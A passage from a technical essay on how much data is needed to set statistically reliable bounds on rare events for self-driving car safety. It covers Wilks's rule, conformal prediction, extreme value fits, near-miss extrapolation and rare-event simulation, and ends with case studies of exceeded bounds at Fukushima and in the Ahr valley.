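Even the 99.1 percent figure is optimistic, because it assumes the cases are independent. The script that searched the video could count the same vehicle several times, and some cases overlapped in time. When other people reuse the deceleration value, they leave out this uncertainty. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) quotes 2.0145 m/s² as a "reasonable foreseeable" deceleration, in a discussion that also lists emergency values of 6.0 and 6.5 m/s².

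Nuclear engineers have the most experience with Wilks's rule. The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to them in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Analysts simulate a reactor accident 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the highest temperature the fuel rod casing reaches. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, tested the procedure on more than 2,700 simulation results from the reactor maker Westinghouse. Shockling treated these results as the whole population, so the true 95th percentile was known to be 1,771 °F. Shockling then drew 59 results at random 10,000 times and noted the highest in each draw. The highest result was on average 150 °F above the true percentile, but it was below it in 5 percent of the draws, as the theory predicts.

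With a larger sample of 181 results, the rule allows the analyst to use the fifth highest as the bound. The average excess fell to about 70 °F, and the bounds that were too low missed by less. More braking data would likewise reduce both unnecessary caution and the size of the error when a bound is too low.

The guarantee also requires the designer to draw only one sample. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* criticizes the 95/95 method because repeating the search can easily give a higher limit. If two independent samples are the same size, the second has the higher maximum half the time. A company that collected five samples of 59 stops and kept the lowest maximum could be only about 78 percent confident of covering 95 percent of cases.

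### The same limit in conformal prediction and scenario optimization

Newer methods let the bound vary with the situation, which can make it much less restrictive, but they need about as much data or more. In conformal prediction, a machine learning model predicts, for example, how hard each driver is likely to brake. The analyst then checks the model on $n$ new cases and sorts its errors from smallest to largest. To leave out at most a share $\alpha$ of future cases, the analyst adds the error of rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ to every prediction. The method works even if the model is poor, though the errors and the bounds are then larger.

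If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, the formula requires error number $n+1$, but there are only $n$ errors. The bound is then infinite by convention (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025, *Extreme Conformal Prediction*). The guarantee still holds, but a car that used this bound would treat every vehicle ahead as able to stop instantly. With 328 cases, the bound is infinite for any $\alpha$ below 0.3 percent.

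Conformal prediction requires about 100 million cases for a target of $10^{-8}$, a third of the number in the table. It needs fewer because it guarantees the exceedance rate only on average over possible samples. When the largest error in a sample of $n$ cases sets the bound, the chance that the bound covers less than a share $\gamma$ of future cases is $\gamma^n$, as in Wilks's rule.

Scenario optimization finds the tightest boundary of a given form that contains every behavior in the sample. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, used the underlying theory to learn how human drivers might respond to a car changing lanes. With $N$ samples, the probability that more than a share $\epsilon$ of future behavior falls outside the boundary is at most

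$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\,\epsilon^j (1-\epsilon)^{N-j}$$

where $k$ grows with the number of adjustable parameters. If the boundary is a single number, $k$ is zero and the sum reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is Wilks's rule again. In the version that Chen and colleagues prove, $k$ is two more than the number of features that describe the situation. With ten features, the analyst would need about $19/\epsilon$ observations for 95 percent confidence instead of $3/\epsilon$, or nearly 2 billion for a target of $10^{-8}$.

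*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Robbins that limits valid for every distribution can come only from the ranked observations. The panicking drivers in the previous section show more simply why a better algorithm wouldn't help. Recordings that happen to contain no panic stop look just like recordings from a place where nobody panics. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs more data or an assumption about the tail.

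### The error in an extrapolated bound

Extreme value statistics supplies such an assumption. It gives a finite bound from 100 hard stops, but the bound can be badly wrong. From the variance in *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010), the standard error of the shape parameter in a large sample is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\xi) \approx \frac{1+\xi}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations above the threshold. For the company's estimate of −0.1 from 100 exceedances, the standard error is 0.09, nearly as large as the estimate itself. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about −0.28 to +0.08.

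A true value of +0.1 is only just outside this interval, but the data don't rule it out. If $\xi$ were +0.1, the standard error would be 0.11 and about one sample in 30 would give an estimate of −0.1 or lower, so a two-sided test at the 5 percent level would not reject +0.1. Reliably distinguishing −0.1 from +0.1 takes around 400 exceedances, or 400,000 km of recordings in the example.

Bolívar, Díaz-Francés and colleagues (2010), in *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions*, found much the same for block maxima when they simulated 10,000 samples for each value of $\xi$. With 100 maxima per sample and a true $\xi$ of either −0.1 or +0.1, about 70 percent of the 95 percent intervals included zero. When the true value was +0.1, about 11 percent of the estimates were negative, wrongly implying that the distribution has an upper limit.

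In the braking example, this difference in $\xi$ moved the billion-kilometer bound from 10 m/s² to 28 m/s², well above the 12 m/s² that modern cars can manage. That comparison overstates the difference somewhat because it kept the scale $\sigma$ at 0.8 m/s², and samples that make $\xi$ too high tend to make $\sigma$ too low. Refitting the scale with $\xi$ held at +0.1 lowers $\sigma$ to about 0.67 m/s² and the bound to about 24 m/s², which is still above what cars can manage. Even for the less strict target of one exceedance per 7.2 million km, the bound would rise from 8.7 to 13.7 m/s², which also exceeds that limit.

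Small samples can also make a worst-case estimate dangerously low. Most short records contain no very rare event, and a curve fitted without one tends to have too short a tail. In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest broke all previous records. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023) report in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* that return levels estimated from data through 2020 had suggested such temperatures were impossible. Their tests on climate simulations and synthetic data showed that fits to short records generally underestimate high return levels.

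Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, cut nearly 13,000 years of simulated weather into short records and fitted a curve to each. Records shorter than about 30 years generally gave estimates of $\xi$ and return levels that were too low. Combining the results from many ten-year records did not remove the bias, even though the records together covered the whole simulation. A company that fitted a separate curve to each month of driving and averaged the bounds could make the same mistake even with a very large dataset.

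### Which end of the interval to use

A designer therefore needs an interval for the return level as well as an estimate. The quick method is to calculate a standard error and extend the interval equally far on both sides of the estimate. In the profile likelihood method, the analyst takes each possible return level, finds the best-fitting curve with that level, and keeps the level if the curve makes the data at least about 15 percent as likely as the best curve overall does. The levels kept form an approximate 95 percent interval.

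These intervals are lopsided because the recorded hard stops conflict with very low return levels, while almost nothing in the recordings conflicts with very high ones. In the example, the interval for the billion-kilometer bound can hardly extend below 7 m/s², about the hardest stop expected in 100,000 km. If the recordings follow the fitted curve closely, the curve with $\xi = 0.1$ is still likely enough to be included, so the interval extends beyond 24 m/s². The estimate of 10 m/s² is near the bottom of this interval. The fitted physical limit of 12 m/s² is even less certain. A tail with $\xi = 0$, which has no limit, fits the data almost as well, so the interval for the limit has an infinite upper end. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* warns of this when the estimated shape is close to zero.

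A symmetric interval can understate the worst case. Bolívar and colleagues tested symmetric and profile likelihood intervals on samples of 50 maxima with a true $\xi$ of −0.1, estimating the level that only one maximum in 100 exceeds. The symmetric intervals contained the true value 86 percent of the time, and every one that missed was too low. The profile likelihood intervals contained it 94 percent of the time, with 4.0 percent too low and 1.6 percent too high.

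The designer should use the upper end for the braking of the car ahead, because setting that bound too low is dangerous, and the lower end for the weakest braking of a vehicle behind, where low values are the dangerous ones.

The designer must also choose how much confidence to require. Suppose the designer estimates the level that only a share $\alpha_1$ of cases exceed, and sets the bound at the upper end of an interval for that level with confidence $1-\alpha_2$. Pasche and colleagues prove that the next case then stays within the bound with a probability of at least $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$. A 95 percent interval thus leaves up to a 5 percent chance that the bound is too low, however small $\alpha_1$ is. If it is too low, every car in the fleet has the same flaw. To guarantee by this rule that the next case has at most a $10^{-8}$ chance of exceeding the bound, the designer could set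 $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ each, but 100 hard stops can't support an interval that strict.

Pasche and colleagues used this rule to extend conformal prediction beyond the largest error in the sample. In their simulations, the plain estimate of the return level often gave too little coverage. The upper end of the profile likelihood interval nearly always gave enough, but with 1,000 cases and a target of $10^{-5}$, calculating it ran into numerical problems in up to 85 percent of runs. They also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 years for testing. The ordinary conformal bounds were infinite at the two strictest levels, while the new ones were finite and met their targets. But the strictest target allowed only 1.4 exceedances in the whole test, so the result at that level is weak evidence.

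With data from 100 hard stops, the designer in the braking example should probably give up on extrapolation and use the 12 m/s² that modern cars can reach. Compared with a bound of 8.7 m/s², this adds a tolerable 3 m to the following distance at 50 km/h in the city, but about 21 m at 130 km/h on a highway, which is considerable. The designer can't use the physical limit for sideways drift, because a car that assumed it could never pass another in the next lane.

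### Highway drivers and a target of one in 100 million

Many planners for self-driving cars predict a whole path for each nearby vehicle and surround it with a tube that should contain the real path with probability $1-\delta$. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) asked how small $\delta$ can be before the tube stops being reliable. The methods they reviewed used values of 0.001 or more. At 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, a tube would fail about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that human drivers achieve a $\delta$ below $10^{-7}$ and argue that a self-driving car needs $10^{-8}$ or less.

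They tested the methods on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways, which they divided into ten-second paths. A model received the first two seconds of a path and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and had to bound the rest. The conditions were extremely generous:

- Every test path had close matches in the training data, within two feet over the first two seconds, so the models never faced an unfamiliar situation.
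- The models knew in advance which lane the driver was heading for.
- An error counted only if it occurred within two seconds, on the assumption that the car would plan again after that.

Most of the methods assume that paths have a normal (Gaussian) distribution around the prediction. This assumption was accurate only down to a $\delta$ of about 0.01. Below that, drivers left the tube far more often than predicted. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low $\delta$, and more data would not have helped, because the assumed distribution had the wrong shape. The tubes were also too wide to be practical, and one for a $\delta$ of about $10^{-7}$ extended into the neighboring lanes, leaving little room for anyone to drive alongside.

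Cheng and colleagues then dropped the Gaussian assumption and used quantile regression, which fits the smallest tube that contains the required share of the training paths. It did much better than the Gaussian model for $\delta$ above 0.1, but soon became unreliable below that. The smallest reliable $\delta$ shrank in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the amount of training data. Extending this trend to a $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$ implies trillions of kilometers of driving. Cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion km in total in 2018. A fleet covering 6 million miles a week, like Waymo's in November 2026, would need about 2,000 years to drive one trillion kilometers.

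Scenario optimization was conservative, since about 5 percent of paths fell outside the boundary and the theoretical limit was 14 percent. But 40,000 closely matched paths could only support a $\delta$ of about $10^{-4}$, roughly what the rule of three would give.

Redundancy can't make up for small samples either. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 times fail together once in 100 million. But two models of human behavior don't fail independently, because when a driver does something very unusual, both models are likely to mispredict it.

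The figure of trillions of kilometers is a rough guide because it depends on extending a straight line over many orders of magnitude. It also applies to predicting whole paths separately for each kind of situation, which is much harder than bounding one number. By Wilks's rule, a single braking bound for highway driving in general needs 300 million observations. At ten seconds each and 108 km/h, that is 90 million km. Waymo's fleet had driven nearly five times that distance by June 2026, but mostly not on highways, and using its data for the bound would require assuming that driving habits stayed the same throughout.

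Cheng and colleagues also conclude that no other method could make better use of the data, citing a theorem from learning theory that the data required must grow at least as fast as $1/\delta$. The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. They did not test extreme value models, which need far less data because they assume a shape for the tail. As the braking example shows, the error is then in the estimate of $\xi$.

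### Contracts on behavior

Cheng and colleagues propose relying on rules that drivers follow with one another, instead of treating human behavior as purely random. They would write these rules as assume-guarantee contracts, in which each party promises to behave in a certain way as long as the others do. For instance, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Learned models would still predict what drivers normally do, while the contracts would exclude the dangerous exceptions through constraints that "agents must surely obey".

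They did not test such contracts on driving data, but simple arithmetic shows what a test would have to establish. For any one encounter,

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{breach}) + P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no breach})$$

A proof like the one in RSS can reduce the last term to zero. The first term depends on how often people break the contract. If drivers break it once in a million encounters, the proof guarantees a failure rate of at most one in a million, which is a hundred times too high for a target of $10^{-8}$. Showing that they break it less than once in 100 million encounters would take about 300 million encounters without a breach.

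People do break such rules, as the driver in the Hamburg braking case did. A contract that "agents must surely obey" is therefore a norm, and when the agents are human, the rate at which they breach it has to be measured like any other exceedance rate.

The proposal still makes measurement easier, because a breach either happens or it doesn't, and a fleet operator can count breaches without learning the shape of every possible path. Contracts are more promising between self-driving cars, because a manufacturer can build them into its software and an assessor can check them before the car goes on the road.

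## Adding information when extreme events are scarce

A company with 100 recorded hard stops needs information from other cities, old records, experts, near misses or simulation to narrow its estimate of the tail without driving for decades. Each source requires an assumption, and the resulting bound is only as reliable as that assumption. Betschinske and colleagues compared ways to reduce the road testing that driver assistance and automated driving need, including extreme value analysis, Bayesian statistics and simulated driving. Several had potential, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace tests on real roads.

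### Pooling records from many places

Thirty years of data from one river are weak evidence about its 100-year flood, so hydrologists combine data from rivers with similar climate and terrain. In the index-flood method, they divide each river's yearly maximums by their average, fit one curve to the scaled values from all the rivers, and multiply that curve by a river's own average to estimate its floods. Twenty rivers with 30 years of data each supply 600 values. The method assumes that the rivers' flood distributions differ only in scale.

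A model of braking could give each city its own frequency of hard stops and its own σ, but use one ξ for all cities. With 100 hard stops from each of 20 cities, the standard error of ξ falls from 0.09 to 0.02. The 95 percent interval around an estimate of −0.1 then runs from −0.14 to −0.06, which rules out an unbounded tail. This calculation assumes that the cities' data are independent, but a holiday weekend can change driving in every city at once. If the errors in the cities' estimates have a correlation of only 0.1, 20 cities provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

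Cities may also differ in ξ itself. A hierarchical model allows for this by treating each city's ξ as a draw from a common distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. It moves the city's own estimate toward the average of all cities and leaves it with the weight

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the city's estimate. Suppose the cities average −0.1 with $\tau = 0.05$, and one city's 100 stops give +0.1 with a standard error of 0.11. The weight is 0.17, and the combined estimate is −0.07. With σ unchanged, the city's billion-kilometer bound drops from 27.8 to about 11 m/s². If the high estimate was a fluke, the model has corrected it. If drivers there really do brake harder, the model has made the bound too low in the city that most needed a high one.

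Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, partially pooled near misses across 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. Their model scored up to 7.5 percent better on a standard measure of fit than models with the same coefficients at every site. It scored between 0.75 and 0.89 at ranking risky situations above safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good ranking helps decide which site to fix first, but it can't confirm that a bound is exceeded no more often than tolerated, because multiplying every predicted risk by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged.

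### Evidence from before systematic measurement

Long before anyone installed river gauges, people cut flood marks into walls and described floods in chronicles. These sources omit ordinary floods, but they may establish that only two floods in 300 years rose above a certain doorstep. If $k$ floods rose above a level $x_0$ in $h$ years, analysts multiply the likelihood of the modern data by

$$F(x_0)^{\,h-k}\prod_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i)$$

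where $F(x_0)$ is the chance that a year's highest flood stays below the level, and $f(x_i)$ is the probability density at the height of each flood that exceeded it. The quiet years count as evidence even though nobody measured them. Engineers who leave such evidence out, as they did in Germany's Ahr valley before the flood of 2021, can badly underestimate the tail.

A carmaker's equivalent might be an older fleet with simple recorders that saved a clip only when the car ahead braked harder than 9 m/s². Suppose this fleet drove 5 million km and saved no clips. The tail fitted to the 100 hard stops, with ξ = −0.1, predicts 0.3 stops above 9 m/s² over that distance. Refitting the same stops predicts about 5 if ξ is fixed at 0 and about 19 if it is fixed at +0.1. The absence of clips is therefore strong evidence against both alternatives, which the detailed recordings could not rule out. The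 panicking drivers in the earlier example would have produced about seven stops above 9 m/s² over 5 million km, so the simple recorders would probably have captured them too.

All this depends on the archive being complete. If the recorders caught only one stop in 20, the tail with ξ = +0.1 would produce about one clip, so an empty archive would not be surprising. The designer also has to assume that the old conditions still apply. Rivers change when people build embankments, and an archive from before anti-lock brakes would describe cars that stopped differently.

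### Priors and expert judgment

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over plausible parameter values, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data. Suppose the designer argues from tire physics that ξ for braking should be about −0.2, give or take 0.1. Combining this prior with the estimate of −0.1 (standard error 0.09) gives about −0.14 (standard error 0.07). The upper end of the 95 percent interval falls from +0.08 to −0.01.

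This prior has as much influence as data from 81 more hard stops would, so an assessor should also ask for the bound under a wider prior. If the two bounds differ greatly, the safety claim depends on the argument from tire physics, which then needs its own evidence. Past studies can supply some. For example, Yue and colleagues limited ξ for near misses to between −1 and 1 because earlier road safety studies had found values in that range.

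Where past data are lacking, analysts ask experts, who are often overconfident. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

Structured elicitation is meant to detect this overconfidence. In Cooke's classical model, experts give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the unknown quantities and also for quantities that the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow on the known quantities get more weight on the unknown ones. Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed studies of this kind with more than 300 experts, and most of the experts failed a statistical test of whether their percentiles matched the true answers. Weighting therefore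 improves on a simple average of opinions, because it can give badly calibrated experts little or no influence.

A dozen or so test questions can only check an expert's estimates of ordinary percentiles. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 questions without a miss to show that the expert's "one in a thousand" values are exceeded no more often than that. It is therefore better to ask experts about things they have seen, such as how hard a car with sports tires can brake or how often drivers press the pedal fully in an emergency. The designer can then calculate the tail from the answers.

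### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

A near miss is a close encounter that did not end in a collision. One common measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Both measures are zero in a crash, so analysts can fit a tail distribution to the smallest values and extend it to zero.

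Near misses could help estimate the share of exceedances that end in a serious crash, which is the weakest number in the earlier calculation of a tolerated rate, but they can't replace data on hard braking. Unlike most extrapolations, those from near misses can often be checked against crash records, which exist for many intersections.

Yue and colleagues trace the use of extreme value theory in road safety to work by Campbell and others in 1996. They credit Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) with the detailed methods that made it popular. In the threshold version, the analyst keeps all encounters closer than $c$ seconds, reverses the sign so that the closest become the largest, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution. The expected number of crashes per year is then

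$$N = m\left(1 + \frac{\xi c}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $m$ is the yearly number of encounters closer than $c$, and the rest is the chance that one of them reaches zero. If ξ is negative and the bracket is zero or less, the fitted tail ends before zero and the predicted number of crashes is zero.

**Surrey, British Columbia.** Yue and colleagues filmed rear-end near misses at three intersections for 11 hours in total and compared their predictions with the daytime crashes recorded from 2013 to 2015. Their article gives totals of 3,310 near misses and 43 crashes, but the figures for the individual sites add up to 1,920 and 25, and the yearly averages match the 25. The table shows crashes per year with 95 percent intervals:

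| Intersection | Observed | Best-fitting model | Threshold read from graphs | Threshold from regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Ave & 128 St | 4.7 (2.6–7.8) | 5.3 (0–51.9) | 23.8 (0.5–390) | 44.1 (9.7–174) |
| 72 Ave & 132 St | 0.3 (0–1.9) | 0.0 (0–2.1) | 0.2 (0–257) | 6.5 (0–67) |
| Fraser Hwy & 168 St | 3.3 (1.6–6.1) | 3.5 (0–37.9) | 357 (25–1,268) | 199 (47–648) |

The best-fitting model's average predictions are close to the crash records, even though its fit was judged only on near misses. But at the site with the most crashes, its interval includes both zero and 52 crashes a year. A better fit also did not reliably mean more accurate predictions. The model with the second-best fit predicted 130.5 crashes a year at Fraser Highway, about 40 times too many, while one that fitted much worse predicted 3.7.

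In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) predicted crash rates from simulated near misses, which planners could also obtain for roads not yet built. A model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries drove the simulated cars through five real intersections in Leeds. They simulated a weekday morning peak hour five times at each intersection and compared the results with police records from 2021 to 2023. The predictions for all five intersections fell within the 95 percent intervals for the actual crash rates when they fitted each run separately and averaged the predictions, compared with three of the five when they pooled the runs before fitting.

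Five out of five is less convincing than it sounds because the sites had only about 17 crashes among them in three years, so the intervals are wide. Someone who predicted 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would also have scored five out of five. The pooled fit also shows how a short tail can mislead. At one intersection, the reported parameters imply that no encounter can come closer than about 0.2 seconds, so the predicted number of crashes was zero, but two had happened there.

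Liu and colleagues' published formula also leaves out a factor. It multiplies the crash probability of a single near miss by the number of observation periods in a year, but not by the number of near misses in each period. At the intersection with the most crashes, their rounded parameters for the pooled runs imply that about 0.35 percent of encounters closer than 0.8 seconds become crashes. Even 20 such encounters in the five simulated hours, about the fewest that Belzile and Davison would fit a tail to, would imply more than 100 crashes a year. The published prediction is 2.11 crashes a year, and the actual rate was 2.67, so their agreement may depend on the omission.

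For *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025) filmed nine intersections in Dhaka for two hours each and found about 141,000 near misses between vehicles and pedestrians. Police had recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes at those intersections in five years. The standard calculation, applied to the best of seven models, predicted 388,392 crashes, or more than 200 a day.

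Anowar and colleagues attribute the excess to pedestrians in Dhaka routinely stepping into gaps of two seconds or less, which makes a close pass normal there. They therefore subtracted the average risk across signal cycles plus 1.45 standard deviations and counted only the remainder, which lowered the prediction to 40.57. But they chose the constant 1.45 themselves and advise others to recalibrate it for each location, so the match with 36 is not an independent test. With the same correction, the other six models predicted between 0 and 698 crashes. One of them fitted the near misses practically as well as the best model but predicted 566 crashes.

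Anowar and colleagues also allowed ξ to lie anywhere between −5 and 5, and three of the seven models produced values below −1. When ξ is below −1, the tail becomes denser toward its upper limit, where it should thin out. A prior like the one used in Surrey would have excluded all three values.

Another weakness of these comparisons is that each study scales up only a few hours of traffic. Liu and colleagues apply a morning peak to all 8,760 hours of the year. The measurements also contain errors. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) warn in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a camera system can do well on standard detection tests but still produce vehicle tracks too unstable for identifying near misses, for example because it confuses two vehicles. Such errors matter most for the closest encounters, which determine the tail.

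### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

The main objection to these predictions is that crashes may not be more extreme versions of near misses. A pedestrian who slips between two slow cars is watching both and can stop, whereas one who gets hit may never have looked. If most near misses come from attentive people leaving small margins and most crashes come from inattention, the tail of the near-miss distribution contains little information about crashes, however many near misses one records. This is the mixed-population problem again, and it would produce a result like Dhaka's where close passes are common and mostly under control.

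The Leeds simulations add to the doubt. The model's near misses resembled those of human drivers, but its crashes did not. It produced no crashes at some intersections and 27 in five simulated hours at another, equivalent to 47,304 a year. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of crashes in the training data. A model can apparently learn how people get into and out of near misses without learning how they crash.

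Defenders of the method can answer that the threshold is meant to address this problem. Raising it excludes more of the deliberate close passes, so a larger share of the remaining encounters involve one person making a mistake and another reacting just in time. Analysts can also treat each type of crash separately, as in Surrey, where both the near misses and the crashes were rear-end. This answer is reasonable for mistakes that usually get corrected, but it does not cover a driver who has fallen asleep and will not correct anything.

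Recordings of real crashes could settle more of the dispute. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NsBM-GAT*, question whether models built on situations researchers merely consider dangerous apply to the moments before actual crashes. Over three years, they filmed 100 crashes by drone at merging and weaving sections in Nanjing, then trained a model on the merging crashes and tested it on the weaving ones. They aimed to warn a driver a few seconds ahead, so the work does not test yearly predictions, but recordings like these would show how often a crash began as an ordinary near miss.

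For now, near misses are more useful for comparing two designs or two intersections than for establishing an absolute rate. Predictions that vary a hundredfold with the choice of threshold can't show that a system meets a target such as $10^{-8}$.

### Simulation that concentrates on rare cases

Simulation can produce crashes without hurting anyone, but an accurate simulator would produce them as rarely as real traffic does. It can also be slow. In the Leeds study, one simulated hour at one intersection took about ten hours to compute. Importance sampling saves runs by making dangerous conditions common and then correcting for having done so. If $f$ is the realistic distribution of conditions and $g$ the one that the analyst draws from, the estimate from $n$ runs is

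$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{crash}_i\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for a crash and zero otherwise. The ratio reduces the weight of each crash by as much as the analyst raised its frequency.

Suppose a single number $Z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, measures how distracted a simulated driver is, and the driver crashes whenever $Z$ exceeds 4. The crash probability is about 1 in 31,600. With ordinary sampling, the analyst needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10 percent. If the analyst instead draws $Z$ from the same distribution shifted to center on 4, about half the runs end in a crash, and the analyst gives each crash the weight $e^{8-4Z}$ to correct for the shift. About 450 runs then give the same accuracy.

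To choose $g$ well, the analyst has to know roughly where the crashes are. Subset simulation finds them in stages. The analyst runs 1,000 cases, keeps the most dangerous tenth, and varies those slightly to generate 1,000 more, accepting only cases at least as dangerous as the mildest one kept. In the example, repeating this gives successive levels of $Z$ of about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and 32 percent of cases beyond the last level are crashes. The estimate is $0.1^4 \times 0.32$, or $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. It takes about 5,000 runs and has a standard error of at least 20 percent. Researchers have also adapted the method to language models.

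Both methods can miss a second way of crashing. If drivers with $Z$ below −4 also crashed, perhaps because they overreact to everything, the true probability would double. Runs that concentrate on high values of $Z$ would almost never include these drivers, and the reported standard error would not reflect the omission.

A larger problem is that both methods assume the simulator models human behavior correctly. If the standard deviation of $Z$ were 1.2 instead of 1, crashes would be about 14 times as common, an error far larger than the 10 percent from sampling. Importance sampling would only have reduced the computing the Leeds simulator needed to produce the figure of 47,304 crashes a year.

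A designer can rely less on simulated people by estimating separately how often a triggering event occurs and how often the system fails when it does. Betschinske and colleagues describe this method, which comes from the safety standard ISO 21448. Multiplying the two estimates gives the expected failure rate. For following distance, road data could supply the rate of very hard stops, and simulation could supply the chance that the self-driving car fails to stop in time. The simulation then depends mostly on the car's own brakes and software, which engineers can test on a track. If each estimate is an upper limit with 97.5 percent confidence, their product is an upper limit with at least 95 percent confidence. The designer still has to estimate how often drivers brake that hard, using only the road data and whatever information can be borrowed from other sources.

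## When engineering bounds were exceeded

Engineers and emergency planners have set bounds on floods, storms and epidemics for much longer than anyone has set them on drivers, and investigators have studied some of the failures in detail. In each of the five cases below, events exceeded a design basis, a fitted limit or an official worst case. In four of them, someone had documented evidence against the bound beforehand.

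### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a flood design basis of 3.1 m above sea level. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* traces this figure to the 1960 earthquake in Chile, whose tsunami reached 3.1 m at a port in the same prefecture. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's own coast sent a tsunami of around 15 m over the site. The plant lost nearly all its electrical power, three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

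The designers had used the largest observation available, the same rule that produced the braking bound from the Aachen video. They had no records of tsunami heights at the site and no evidence of past earthquakes directly offshore, and they took this lack of data as support for 3.1 m. They also knew that earthquakes of around magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, both in geological settings like Japan's. Yet they planned for the wave that had crossed the ocean from a Chilean earthquake, but not for an earthquake of that size nearby.

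The plant's owner, TEPCO, later recalculated the tsunami height several times. In 2009, a method that Japanese civil engineers had agreed on in 2002 gave 6.1 m, but it assumed that no earthquake in the trench off Fukushima would cause a tsunami. In response to the 6.1 m result, TEPCO raised the motors of some cooling pumps but left the emergency diesel generators unprotected. Between 2007 and 2009, it also tried a model from a government research body that allowed for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake in that trench. This gave a height of around 15 m, close to that of the actual tsunami.

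TEPCO and the regulator decided that the result needed more study, and the civil engineers were still reviewing it in March 2011. The review was defensible because TEPCO had several calculations with very different answers, but leaving the plant unchanged in the meantime was a mistake. The IAEA notes that watertight rooms or higher ground could have protected key equipment, and neither measure depends on knowing which calculation is right.

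The earthquake also shook the reactor buildings much harder than the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment from the shaking. Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes but not against floods. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running and helped operators bring Units 5 and 6 to a safe shutdown.

Before the accident, Japan did not require owners to reassess natural hazards during a plant's lifetime. A new regulator, set up in 2012, issued rules in 2013 that require a new evaluation of earthquake and tsunami hazards and stronger measures against losing all safety functions at once.

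### The Ahr valley, 2021

German officials based their flood bound for the river Ahr on a return period. Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023) gives the 100-year flood at the village of Altenahr as 241 m³/s before July 2021. Hazard maps also showed an "extreme" flood, which the state normally calculated by multiplying the 100-year flow by 1.26. For Altenahr, that gives about 304 m³/s.

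*Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2022), a report by the state environment agency, Landesamt für Umwelt Rheinland-Pfalz, estimates that the flow of the Ahr reached 750 to 1,000 m³/s on the night of July 14, 2021. The water at Altenahr rose to about 10 m, where the highest reading since 1946 had been 3.7 m. Debris blocking the bridges accounted for 2 to 3 m of that height. The flood killed 134 people in the valley.

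Much larger floods had struck the valley in 1804 and 1910. Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues (2023) explain in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* that the official estimate left them out because continuous measurements begin only in 1946. But two researchers had published reconstructions of both floods in 2014, based on flood marks and old cross sections of the river. German guidance recommended using such evidence but did not require it. Caution is reasonable because estimating a flow from a mark on a wall takes a lot of work, and people have altered many rivers since.

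Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect of the omission in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the 74 yearly maximums from 1946 to 2019, then repeated the fit with five historical floods included. The ranges in the table are 90 percent intervals.

| | Gauge record only | With historical floods |
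|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s (269–365) |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s (465–795) |
| Return period of 1,090 m³/s, the estimated flow in 1804 | Over 100 million years | About 8,700 years (2,600–58,700) |

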